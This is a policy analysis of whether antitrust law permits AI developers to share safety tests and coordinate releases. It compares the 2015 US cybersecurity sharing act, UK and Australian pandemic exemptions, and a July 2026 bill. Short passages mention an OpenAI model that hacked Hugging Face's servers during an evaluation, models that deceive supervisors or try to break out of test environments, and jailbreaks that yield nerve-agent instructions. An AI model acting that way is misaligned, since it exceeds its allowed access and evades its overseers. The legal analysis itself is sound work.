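On 17 November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published the views of a panel of antitrust experts. It had asked them whether an agreement between AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities should get special protection, or whether existing law was enough. Of the seven experts it quotes, four favoured guidance over an exemption, two rejected an exemption without asking for guidance, and one thought explicit coordination needed either an exemption or guidance.

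Several of the experts distrusted Congress more than they trusted the agencies. One expected a single statutory exemption to be incoherent. Another noted that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law. That is an advantage while the technology is changing, but it can also leave developers without guidance. Two agencies withdrew 24-year-old guidelines and had apparently not replaced them almost two years later.

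One expert wanted "prompt (!)" replies to requests for letters and also warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another, who rejected an exemption, suggested that a technical standards organisation could deal with safety concerns under existing law.

The experts are anonymous and the Chamber does not give the size of the panel, so the result is at best a rough indication of professional opinion. Still, the Chamber asked about slowing releases, where the case for an exemption is strongest, and hardly anyone wanted one. The experts would presumably see even less need for an exemption for testing.

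### Do the existing procedures suffice?

Miller argues that developers can do more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, and this seems right for planned testing. A and B could apply for a letter covering a standing programme, file a research venture notice when they sign their agreement, and keep launch dates and prices from the testers. They would have to wait about three months, but only once. After that, they would face little risk of government action, and a rival that sued them and won could recover only its actual loss.

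The objection about speed is much stronger in an emergency. If A discovers that its new model can help design a pathogen, and suspects that B's model can too, neither agency's normal procedure will produce an answer before the two companies need to talk. The agencies could fix this without Congress by reviving the seven-day procedure for AI safety, though they might have to consider conduct that had already started, as Delrahim did. Seven days is still a long time to wait before making a single phone call, so general guidance would be better for that.

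No letter can fully answer the objection about private claimants, because the agencies cannot stop them from suing. Only Congress can do that, and a bill introduced in July 2026 is intended to. The problem matters less for testing that leaves each company free to launch when it likes, because a rival would have trouble showing that it had lost anything. If companies coordinated a delay, though, business customers could claim that they had to wait for a better model, and the damages could be enormous. The Justice Department would also be reluctant to approve a delay. The existing procedures are therefore reasonably good for planned tests, poor for urgent ones and close to useless for delay.

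No developer appears to have requested a business review letter or advisory opinion on AI safety. Mondaq recommends business review letters to AI companies but mentions none requested or issued on that subject. A request could be pending, since the Justice Department does not have to publish requests until it acts on them.

Developers have some reasons not to ask. A request takes work, attracts attention and might produce a public refusal. Their lawyers may also think that testing released models is already legally safe enough. But a company that says antitrust law is stopping it from testing a rival's unreleased model could describe the test to the Department and ask. A refusal would be much better evidence that developers need an exemption than anything they have offered so far, and a favourable letter would let them start testing.

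## Cybersecurity information sharing: an exemption without notice

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued the policy statement on cyber threats that Stanley Woodward alluded to in September 2026. The statement made it easier for American companies to warn each other about hackers. In December 2015 Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempts such warnings from antitrust law. Companies that use the exemption don't have to notify a competition authority before or afterwards.

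### The 2014 statement

A bank that has been hacked can send other banks the malware's signature, a string of data that identifies the malware, so that they can block it. By 2014 some companies hesitated to share such information with competitors because their advisers had warned of antitrust problems.

The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* says that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing. Bill Baer, who then led the Justice Department's antitrust division, called the question "an antitrust no-brainer". The agencies would apply the rule of reason, and they expected few problems because companies nearly always share this information to protect their networks. A malware signature also reveals nothing about prices or business plans, so it is unlikely to help competitors raise prices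 or cut output.

The Department had reviewed only one cybersecurity arrangement, in October 2000. The Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit, wanted energy companies to share best practices and information about vulnerabilities, and perhaps later about attacks as they happened. The Department had no objection, partly because the companies would not discuss prices, purchasing or future product innovation. Developers A and B would struggle to meet that last condition, since an unreleased model is a future product.

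### Why a statement was not enough

Like a business review letter, the statement did not stop private claimants or states from suing. Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) noted that the statement offered no safe harbour or protection from liability, which was a main reason companies had supported legislation. The agencies also called their analysis "intensely fact-driven", which gave cautious lawyers a reason to review every exchange.

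Besides antitrust liability, a company that reported a vulnerability risked exposing proprietary information and facing shareholder lawsuits, according to CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026). The 2015 Act therefore also limits liability for sharing and keeps information given to the government out of public records. If companies shared more after 2015, these protections may have been the reason, rather than the antitrust exemption.

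Just Security suggests that the Act may have done little to change what antitrust law permitted but made the law much clearer. That seems right, since the agencies had said 20 months earlier that properly designed sharing was unlikely to be a problem. Companies gained a defence they could use against any claimant, including under similar state antitrust laws.

### What the exemption covers

The exemption is in section 1503(e) of title 6 of the U.S. Code. It lets two or more private entities exchange cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, or help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat. The entities can be companies or non-profits of any size, with no market-share limit.

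The definitions do most of the work:

- A **cybersecurity threat** is an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the data in it.
- A **cyber threat indicator** is information needed to describe or identify such a threat, such as a security vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control.
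- A **defensive measure** is something applied to a system to detect, prevent or mitigate a threat or vulnerability, such as a filter for malicious code. Measures that seriously damage someone else's system do not count.

The exemption covers only information shared for a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting a system or its data from a threat or vulnerability. Companies must first remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat. The recipient must respect any lawful limits the sender puts on using the information. So A could give B details of a security flaw on condition that B used them only for defence, whereas they could lose the European block exemption if they put a comparable limit on research results.

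The Act does not permit price-fixing, market division, monopolisation or boycotts. It also does not permit companies to exchange price or cost information, customer lists or information about future competitive planning.

Of the four ways to time a notice, this exemption uses the one in which companies give no notice and prove later that they qualify. If a rival sued, A and B would presumably have to show that their exchange fitted the definitions and had the required purpose. They would not have to prove that it benefited customers, and they would owe nothing if they succeeded.

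Requiring notice of each exchange would have been impractical. The government's automated sharing system handled more than 10 million indicators and defensive measures in 2024, or about 28,000 a day. Two AI developers might exchange test reports only a few times a year, so notice would be much less of a burden for them. The need for urgent calls between researchers is a better reason to exempt them.

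### How much sharing followed

The official figures come mainly from that automated system, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has run since 2016. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), the volume rose from 1.7 million items in 2017 to 12 million in 2020, fell to about 800,000 in 2022 and recovered to 10.3 million in 2024. The fall came after one federal participant stopped sharing. One private cybersecurity platform, which joined in March 2024, accounted for most of the recovery. The number of non-federal participants fell from 252 in 2020 to 87 in 2024.

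These figures are weak evidence about the antitrust exemption, which matters most when companies share directly with each other. Companies do not have to report those exchanges, and there seems to be no official count of them. The CNAS article credits the Act with helping industry centres for exchanging threat information grow. Michael Daniel, one of its three authors, runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share such information, so he is well informed but has an interest in the law's survival. Many of the centres existed before the Act, according to the 2014 statement.

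The *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General, 2025) says that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024, and that inspectors general from several departments knew of no harm to privacy. But the Act does not require them to review effects on competition. No court appears to have interpreted the antitrust exemption, and there is no well-known example of a cartel using it as cover. This is mildly reassuring, though an exemption without notice gives officials few chances to discover abuse.

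### Two lapses and another deadline

Congress wrote the Act to expire after about ten years. It lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025, when the government shut down, and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Congress then extended the Act to 30 September 2026, and later to 11 December 2026.

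The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. A vote to begin debate on the Senate's own defence bill failed in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that separate long-term renewal bills have stalled because Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, wants a provision to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The dispute is unrelated to competition, but it threatens newer projects such as Gold Eagle, the Treasury's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. Industry groups say Gold Eagle depends on the Act, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

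The Act continues to protect what companies shared before a lapse, but not what they share during one. If A and B had exchanged threat information from 6 to 26 October 2025, no exemption would have covered them on any of those 21 days. They could still have argued that the exchange was lawful under the rule of reason, but would have risked treble damages if they lost. Wiley Rein's *Expiration of Critical Cyber Information Sharing Law Creates Confusion* warned that companies might have to reassess antitrust risk case by case, which the Act had largely made unnecessary.

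It is unclear whether the later renewals cover the gap. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes the February renewal as retroactive to 30 September 2025. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) says that it changed only the expiry date. Both could be right, because the Act applies to a single period that began in December 2015, and moving the end of that period arguably covers any gap. However, one senator had proposed a bill that specifically provided retroactive protection, which suggests he was not sure a new date would be enough. A company that shared information during the gap has a good argument that the Act protects it, but no company has tested that argument yet.

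The lapses also provide some evidence about whether companies need an exemption. Threat information sharing does not seem to have collapsed, although CNAS quotes a legislative staffer's estimate that expiry might cut it by 80 to 90%. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the first lapse appeared to have a limited effect, and Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension. However, the lapses were short, and many companies probably expected Congress to renew the Act.

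Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Developers that have never tested each other's unreleased models are more like those newcomers than like companies with ten years of practice. If Congress gave an AI exemption an expiry date, it could reduce this problem by protecting existing programmes for a year or two after that date.

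### Which of A and B's exchanges would qualify?

The Act does not specifically address AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). But its definitions are broad, and AI models run on information systems. Daniel thinks there is a good argument that the definitions cover much of what AI companies need to share, though he would like Congress to update them.

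The table gives a rough reading of the Act for things A and B might exchange for security or safety reasons.

| Exchange | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Internet addresses used by hackers trying to steal a model | Yes |
| A prompt that makes a model leak customers' data | Very probably |
| A software vulnerability that B's model found during a test | Yes |
| A jailbreak that produces instructions for a nerve agent | Unclear |
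| Signs that a customer is distilling a model | Unclear |
| B's score on a test of hacking ability | Probably not |
| A finding that B's model can help design a pathogen | No |
| A finding that B's model deceives its supervisors | Probably not |
| Access to an unreleased model | Only for cybersecurity work |
| Launch dates and training plans | No |
| A promise to postpone a launch | No |

The jailbreak is a hard case because a model that explains how to make a nerve agent may be running on a secure computer. Nobody has stolen any data, and the harm would happen elsewhere. A and B could argue that the model's safety filter is a security control and that the jailbreak defeats it, but a rival would reply that the Act is about protecting computers and data.

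Whether distillation counts as a threat is uncertain for a different reason. The definition excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service, and a distiller who pays for an account and asks many questions may have done little more than that. If the distiller used stolen passwords, A and B would have a much better case that the conduct was a threat. Daniel and CNAS want Congress to cover distillation explicitly.

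A model's own misconduct can also count as a threat. Just Security mentions an OpenAI model that, during an evaluation, hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could probably use the exemption to tell competitors which vulnerabilities the model exploited. A general assessment of how often the model tries to break out of its test environment would fit the definitions less easily.

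The Act therefore fits most of the threats and some of the vulnerabilities that the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange, but it covers very little information about dangerous capabilities. A and B could rely on it for the threats and vulnerabilities it covers and file a research venture notice for the rest of their testing. A rival that proved a $100 million loss would then recover nothing if the loss came from a protected exchange, and $100 million if it came from testing within the notice.

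### Could Congress just widen the definitions?

The House's defence bill would add a definition of AI to the Act and address AI used strictly for cybersecurity. That might help a company share an AI tool that detects malware, but it would not obviously cover a test for biological weapons risks. Congress could instead add dangerous capabilities to the information companies may share. A bill introduced in July 2026 follows the Act's model for a range of AI risks.

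The case for an exemption is weaker for model evaluations than for threat indicators, because tests of an unreleased model can reveal its capabilities, training methods and launch date. Mondaq considers the 2014 statement a useful model for sharing technical threats and vulnerabilities, but considers discussions of capabilities, release timing and training investment more likely to raise antitrust concerns. The small number of leading developers increases the risk, since each can more easily use what it learns to predict what the others will do.

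The required purpose is also a weaker safeguard for evaluations. A bank has few reasons to want a malware signature except to block the malware. B has obvious safety and commercial reasons to test A's next model, and the same test serves both. If B's testers find a serious flaw, B may also gain from the delay while A fixes it. A court could believe that B's researchers were sincerely worried about safety and still find that its product managers had used the results to plan a launch. The 2015 Act does not spell out who inside each company may see shared information, so an exemption for model evaluations would need to add a rule about who may see the results.

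## Pandemic exemptions: prompt notice, interim permission and prior approval

In March 2020, with supermarkets short of goods and hospitals short of masks, governments had days to decide whether competitors could work together. Britain let companies start at once and report their agreements within 14 days. Australia required permission first but granted it over a weekend. The United States' procedure under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, required several official approvals and took months.

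The British and Australian measures also protected agreements to limit what customers could buy, which most of the regimes described so far exclude. Such agreements are the closest equivalent to coordinated delay.

### The UK's groceries order

A British minister can exclude agreements from the national ban on restrictive agreements if there are "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". The exclusion can apply retroactively. The government announced on 19 March 2020 that it would use this power for supermarkets, and made *The Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* on 27 March. The order took effect the next day, although by convention Parliament gets at least 21 days' notice. Four similar orders, issued on the same day or by the end of April, covered hospitals in England, hospitals in Wales, ferries to the Isle of Wight, and dairy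 producers.

The groceries order listed eight things that retailers and their suppliers could do together. They could limit how much of a product each customer bought, cut the range of products, share staff, exchange daily stock levels, and coordinate opening hours or temporary closures. They could also cooperate on helping vulnerable customers, supplying areas at risk of shortages, and information about delivery and storage services. They could do these things only to prevent or reduce disruption caused by the coronavirus, and they could not share information about costs or prices. The order set no market-share limit.

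For a qualifying agreement made between 1 March and 27 March, the order treated the ban as never having applied. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion)* (2020) explains that this was because some businesses might already have started cooperating in response to the outbreak. Supermarkets that had acted 18 days before the government announced the policy therefore got full protection.

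An agreement was protected only if someone notified the Secretary of State in writing within 14 days of its date or, if it was already in operation, within 14 days of the order taking effect. The notice had to name the parties, describe the agreement, and give its date and the groceries it concerned. The order made no provision for late notice.

### What the notices told the government

The government published the notices in a register, *Competition law exclusion orders relating to coronavirus (COVID-19)*. The groceries entries are numbered up to G18, which suggests 18 notifications in about six months. An official could have read them all in an afternoon, and they were far fewer than the European Commission's backlog in 1967.

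Tesco's *Notification under Article 8 of the Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus)* (2020), the last of the 18, is typical of the information officials received. In two pages, it describes how Asda, Sainsbury's, Tesco and Iceland agreed with a Northern Irish government department to give vulnerable people priority for home deliveries. The supermarkets matched the department's list of names against their own customer lists and emailed the people they found. Two AI developers could describe a joint test in this much detail without revealing anything dangerous.

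The same notice shows that it can be hard to tell when the 14 days begin. The supermarkets had been in talks with the department since 6 April, put the agreement into effect from 13 May, and notified it on 26 May. Counting from 13 May, they were one day inside the limit. But the order's definition of an agreement included a concerted practice, which requires no promise, so a challenger might have argued that the supermarkets were already coordinating in April and had therefore notified too late.

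Iceland's *Notification under Article 8 of the Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus)* (2020) gives a commencement date of 10 April for an arrangement between seven supermarkets, but Iceland did not file it until 20 May, 40 days later. The delay may not have mattered, because Tesco's notice refers to an earlier notification, dated 10 April, of what seem to be the same activities. The order required notice of the agreement and did not say that every party had to give it. Still, even large companies with good lawyers left room for dispute about whether notice was given on time, and researchers sharing findings about a model would probably keep less tidy records. A rule for AI could avoid the problem by counting the notice period from an event that is easy to date, such as the first time one developer gives another access to a model.

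### What stopped abuse, and how the orders ended

Nobody had to approve the agreements or attend the supermarkets' meetings. The main safeguards were the list of permitted activities, the ban on sharing costs and prices, and the public register. The government did not publish the register until 21 May, nearly eight weeks after the order took effect. Notices also went to the business minister rather than to the CMA, which enforces competition law. The CMA did warn, in a statement quoted by Cleary Gottlieb, that it would not tolerate companies using the crisis as "cover" for non-essential collusion.

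In the same statement, the CMA promised not to act against necessary cooperation even if the orders did not cover it. Like a business review letter, that promise could not stop a private lawsuit. *Feeding the nation in times of crisis*, an article in the Competition Law Journal, argues that the groceries order was valuable mainly because companies no longer had to assess whether their agreements were lawful. On this view, a careful company could have defended most of what the order permitted even without it. But purchase limits agreed between most of a country's supermarkets would have been much harder to defend.

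The government does not appear to have later found any harm from the groceries agreements. That is weak reassurance, because officials could not tell from a two-page notice whether managers had also talked about prices. The Department admitted from the start that companies might learn how their competitors operate, but thought that keeping food on the shelves mattered more.

The groceries order originally had no expiry date and was to last until the minister gave at least 28 days' notice that the disruption was over. A parliamentary committee doubted that ministers had the power to end similar orders by notice alone, so the government changed the procedure to require new legislation. According to the Department's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusions)* (2020), the groceries order ended on 8 October 2020, when contracts to supply food to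 people shielding at home ran out. The dairy order had a three-month limit and expired on 1 August. The ferry order and the first two hospital orders, which had no time limit, lasted until July 2021.

Ministers made a second groceries order that December, partly because they feared disruption at the ports after Brexit. The Department's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order* (2020) describes two changes that would also suit an exemption for AI. Companies had to state which disruption they were trying to prevent, and the order had a fixed expiry date, 31 March 2021. The Department conceded that large retailers might gain an advantage over small ones by sharing information among themselves. It replied that small retailers could make agreements too, but that option would do little to help an AI start-up if no leading developer wanted to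 test with it.

### Australia's weekend permission

In Australia, companies that want protection apply to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC). It can authorise conduct if the benefit to the public outweighs the detriment, including any loss of competition. The ACCC can therefore count safety as a benefit, whereas an American court following *Professional Engineers* would refuse to weigh it. The ACCC later listed a safer environment for customers and staff among the benefits of the supermarkets' cooperation.

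The drawback is that, under section 88(6) of the *Competition and Consumer Act 2010 (Cth)*, the ACCC cannot authorise anything companies did before it decided their application. Section 91 lets the ACCC grant interim authorisation while it considers the application, but interim authorisation doesn't cover anything done before it was granted either.

Coles applied for authorisation on Friday 20 March 2020 on behalf of itself, Woolworths, ALDI and Metcash. The ACCC granted interim authorisation on Monday afternoon, according to its announcement, *Supermarkets to work together to ensure grocery supply*. The supermarkets could then coordinate on supply but could not agree on retail prices. A government taskforce that included the ACCC was already meeting regularly, so officials knew about the problem before the application arrived.

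The ACCC gave interim permission quickly and corrected it afterwards. It replaced the first permission with a conditional one after three days, and narrowed it again on 9 June. It made its final decision on 3 September, 167 days after the application. The Consumers' Federation of Australia's *Joint Consumer Group Submission to ACCC* (2020) had pointed out that much could change during a process of that length. By September the interim permission had already covered the worst of the panic buying, so the final decision mattered mainly for the period that followed.

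Supervision was much closer in Australia than in Britain. The ACCC's *Coles Group Limited* (2022), an interim decision from March, describes the rules in place by then. The supermarkets could coordinate only at, or as a result of, meetings that a government body convened or attended. They had to give the ACCC two clear working days' notice of any new forum, and it could object. ACCC staff also attended meetings. A company that broke a condition lost its protection.

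One emergency exception allowed the supermarkets to discuss urgent safety measures within 24 hours of a government announcement about COVID-19, without waiting for a meeting. They had to give the ACCC as much notice as reasonably practicable and report the measures at the next relevant meeting.

Coles told the ACCC that the companies had reached only a few agreements, but that shortages would probably have lasted considerably longer without the discussions. Coles was asking for a renewal, so it had an incentive to say this. The ACCC reported that nobody had raised concerns in two years. Its staff had sat in on meetings, so this is better evidence than the absence of reported concerns in Britain, but it is not a study of the effects on competition.

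The cooperation lasted much longer than expected in March 2020. The ACCC renewed the permission twice, and the second renewal ran until 31 March 2023, nine months earlier than the end date Coles had requested.

### Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

American companies can get a defence against antitrust claims by joining a "voluntary agreement" under section 708 of the Defense Production Act. Several things have to happen first:

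1. The President, or an official acting for him, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes.
2. Officials and companies draft the agreement at meetings announced at least seven days ahead. A government official chairs them, the Justice Department and the FTC take part, and there is a full transcript.
3. The responsible official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary.
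4. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chairman, finds that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose.

On 27 March 2020, the day Britain made its groceries order, President Trump delegated this power to the health and homeland security secretaries. The Federal Emergency Management Agency held a public meeting in May on a draft agreement for making and distributing medical supplies. The agreement took effect on 17 August, 143 days after the delegation, but it was only a framework. Companies could do little under it until they had a more specific "plan of action", and the first plan, for protective equipment, came in December. The five medical distributors that used the agencies' seven-day review procedure had received their answer in April.

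Participants who wait get a strong defence against criminal charges and civil claims under both federal antitrust law and similar state laws. It would protect them against the rival in the running example as well as the government. They have to prove that they followed the agreement and the rules, and they lose the defence if the claimant shows that they acted in order to violate antitrust law.

The government also learns more than under either of the other systems, because its officials help write the agreement and companies must keep records for inspection. The 2020 agreement does not seem to have led to any finding of harm, but it started late and was closely supervised, so there was little opportunity for harm.

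Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could plausibly cover AI, because the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. In October 2023, President Biden issued an order that used a different part of the Act to make developers report safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Reporting to the government did not protect developers that shared results with each other.

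### A dangerous capability on a Friday night

Suppose developer A discovers on a Friday night that its unreleased model can help design a pathogen. It suspects that developer B's model can too, and B plans to launch on Monday morning. A wants to warn B, test B's model over the weekend, and agree with B that neither company will launch until they understand the problem.

The table shows when A and B could start with protection if their country had copied each system for AI.

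| System | Nothing in place on Friday | Arrangement already in place |
|---|---|---|
| UK exclusion order | At once, but only if a minister later makes a backdated order | At once, with notice within 14 days |
| Australian authorisation | Monday afternoon, at the speed of 2020 | Friday night, if an urgent-measures clause applies |
| Section 708 | Probably months later | As soon as the agreed supervision allows |

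If no order already existed, A and B would have to risk acting without legal protection under the British system. In 2020 the government took eight days to turn its announcement into law, and nobody acting in early March could have known that protection would be backdated to 1 March. A minister could reduce the risk by promising on Saturday morning to backdate an order, but A and B's protection would still depend on the wording.

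The Australian system gives them a definite answer sooner, but nothing can protect the weekend. If A and B test B's model on Saturday and the ACCC approves the plan on Monday, Saturday's testing stays exposed to a lawsuit. By Monday afternoon B would also have launched. (B could still postpone the launch on its own.)

An urgent-measures clause would solve most of this. A would email the authority on Friday night and call B straight away. At the next supervised meeting, A would report what they had done. The clause would need a different trigger from Australia's, since no government announcement would precede the discovery. A result above a published threshold on an agreed test might work. The clause could also let A and B hold back both launches for a few days, but any longer delay would require approval.

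The outcome for A and B therefore depends most on whether someone has done the legal work before Friday. All three systems are tolerable for them if a suitable arrangement exists, but otherwise only a promise of backdating helps much.

### Emergencies end, and the need for testing does not

The pandemic measures met a temporary need. Once shelves were full, supermarkets had no good reason to discuss stock levels, and the ACCC considered it "vital" that their cooperation end at that point. AI developers, however, will have a reason to test each other's models as long as they keep building more capable ones. If a government tied an AI exemption to a declared emergency, it would have to either withdraw the protection while developers still needed it or keep declaring an emergency indefinitely.

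The American sealift programme is a better precedent for a continuing need. Since the 1990s, shipping companies have used a section 708 agreement to plan in advance with the government how they would carry military cargo in a war. Developers could similarly spend a year negotiating a standing agreement on testing, while a delay of months would do little harm, and then use it at short notice.

An expiry date in a pandemic exemption stops companies from cooperating after the need has passed. It would also be useful in a standing exemption for safety testing, because it would force officials to check every few years whether developers were using the exemption only for testing and whether smaller companies had suffered. The British hospital and ferry orders relied on a promise of constant review and lasted about 16 months, while the dairy order ended on schedule after three months. This suggests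 that a fixed date is better than a promise of review.

A permission that expires before it is renewed leaves a gap in protection, like the ones in the American cybersecurity law. Australia avoided such a gap in March 2022, when Coles applied for a renewal only three weeks before its permission expired. The ACCC could not finish a full review in time, so it granted another interim authorisation six days before the expiry. A legislature could prevent gaps by keeping the old protection in force until the authority decides on a renewal, provided the developers applied on time.

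The expiry of an exemption does less to protect competition in AI than it did in groceries. What a developer learns from testing a rival's unreleased model may stay valuable for a year or more, while a supermarket's knowledge of its rival's stock levels is useless within days.

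## The US bill of July 2026: no notice for testing, prior notice for coordinated delay

A bill now before the US Congress would exempt some cooperation between AI developers from antitrust law. Unlike the pandemic exemptions, this one would have no expiry date. Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) introduced the bill as S. 5105 on 23 July 2026. Representatives Bob Latta (Republican) and George Whitesides (Democrat) sponsored the House version, H.R. 9914.

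Under the bill, developers could test each other's models and exchange the results without notifying anyone. Before delaying a model together, they would have to notify the Justice Department in writing, but they would not have to wait for an answer.

The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), a press release from Sen. Jim Banks's office, describes it as a narrow safe harbour for sharing threat information and coordinating defensive measures. The press release doesn't mention the bill's most controversial provision, which would also allow companies to agree to postpone an AI release.

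### The six covered risks

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* protects only work on "covered artificial intelligence security risks". There are six:

- theft, distillation, weaponisation or deployment of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an entity one of them controls, in a way that poses a significant threat to national security
- substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
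- disruption of critical infrastructure that is likely to have a significant impact on security or public health
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system, including because the system deceives them
- AI that improves itself or other AI autonomously and so creates a substantial risk of any of the above
- vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above or benefits one of the four countries.

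This list would settle most of the cases left doubtful by the 2015 cybersecurity act. It covers a jailbreak that produces instructions for a nerve agent, as well as a finding that developer B's model can help design a pathogen or deceives its supervisors. The bill also defines unauthorised access to include systematic querying meant to distil a model. Distillation by an American start-up would count only if it created a substantial risk of one of the other harms.

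Some ordinary safety work falls outside the list. The bill would cover the tests for scheming in OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 exercise, but not the tests for flattery and factual accuracy. It would probably also not cover testing whether a model helps plan an attack on a sporting event, unless the attack involved one of the listed weapons or threatened critical infrastructure.

### Testing and sharing without notice

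Section 3(a)(1) lets two or more organisations outside the federal government exchange information or assistance relating to a covered risk. They must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with that risk, which can include identifying, evaluating or testing it. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one organisation could lend a developer its testing tools and the researchers who know how to use them.

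This covers almost everything that joint safety testing involves. The risks can arise during development and training, so unreleased models qualify. There is no market-share limit, and the companies do not need a written agreement. A researcher could call her counterpart at a competitor to warn of a shared flaw without filing anything before or after.

An action can still count as "exclusive" if an insubstantial part of it serves other purposes. Suppose A and B spend 20 of their 21 days testing for weapons risks and one day testing for flattery. A court might well ignore that one day, which is about 5% of the project. It probably would not ignore five days, or 24%. A and B could reduce the problem by treating the flattery tests as a separate project, which would not have the bill's protection but would be fairly safe under existing law.

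Mixed motives are harder to separate than mixed tests. A company that fixes a dangerous flaw also gets a product that is easier to sell. If a court counted that commercial benefit as another purpose, hardly any company could use the exemption. A court would therefore more likely ask what the companies were trying to find out and what they did with the results. The bill does not specify which approach a court should take.

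Under the bill, this part of the exemption does not permit price-fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. The equivalent list in the 2015 act also includes customer lists and information about future competitive planning, which the bill omits. A practical reason to omit planning information is that a tester can hardly examine an unreleased model without learning something about its developer's plans. But the omission removes a clear rule against exchanging launch dates. A and B would still have to show that any date they exchanged related to a covered risk and served the exclusive purpose.

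Section 3(b) partly makes up for this. A company that receives information or assistance must use it for a covered security purpose and have "reasonable internal controls" that limit other uses. For A and B, that would probably mean the usual separation between testers and commercial staff.

The condition seems to apply to each recipient separately. If B's product managers read A's test results, B could lose the exemption while A kept it. This makes an unplanned call riskier for a start-up, which may have six employees who all work on the product. The larger company could send the start-up a one-page set of rules before they talked, but a court would have to decide whether those rules were reasonable for a company that small.

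### Delay after a written notice

Section 3(a)(2) lets companies coordinate or agree to delay or limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. Their only purpose must be to reduce covered risks. Before they begin the delay, they must send written notice to the Assistant Attorney General in charge of the Justice Department's antitrust division. The notice must describe the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

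The notice has very little legal effect beyond meeting this condition. The bill sets no waiting period, so A and B could email the notice at 9:00 and start the delay at 9:01. The Department does not have to reply, and its silence would not count as approval. Unlike a notification under the old European system or a research venture notice, a notice under this bill would not by itself limit fines or damages. Companies that file could still lose all protection if a court later doubts their purpose.

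The Department would also have to withhold the notice from the public and could use it only to seek an injunction under section 4 of the bill. Read literally, the limit on use would stop the Department from using the notice as evidence in a criminal case, and perhaps from passing it to the FTC. Secrecy makes sense if the notice describes a way to build a weapon. But customers waiting for a model might never learn that its developer had agreed with a competitor to hold it back. A shorter public statement could disclose the agreement without describing the risk.

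The bill does not require an end date, and it is not clear that "scope" includes one. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's research institute as saying that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Two developers could meet the bill's notice requirement without specifying any of these, but it would then be harder to convince a court that the delay was about safety.

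The bill states no remedy for companies that forget to notify. They could presumably end the delay, send a notice and agree on a new delay, but the bill would not protect what they had already done, because it does not retroactively clear conduct of any kind.

The exemption's exclusions, from price-fixing to boycotts, apply only to testing and sharing, not to coordinated delay. This may be because a joint delay restricts supply by design, so a ban on cartel-like conduct could cancel the permission. But the omission leaves a gap for boycotts. Suppose A and B notify the Department and then agree not to supply their newest models to a start-up whose safeguards they consider weak. Their agreement limits the "use" of AI, but it also looks like a boycott. The start-up could argue that A and B had a commercial purpose, but it could not rely on the express exclusion of boycotts.

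### Who decides whether the exemption applies

The exemption is an affirmative defence, meaning that the companies have to raise it and prove it. If a rival sues A and B, they must show that they probably acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose the bill requires. The burden is the same for testing and for delay, and the same whether the claimant is a rival, a customer or a state. (The bill borrows the 2015 act's definition of antitrust laws, which includes similar state laws.)

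If A and B prove the defence, they owe nothing. If they fail, the rival must still prove its case under the ordinary rules. Courts would normally judge testing under the rule of reason, which gives A and B a good chance of winning. They may judge delay under the per se rule, so a failed defence could lead almost directly to treble damages.

A court therefore decides only after developers have acted whether they were protected, even if they gave notice on time. The two branches differ in that the Justice Department would learn of every protected delay before it began, but might never learn of the testing.

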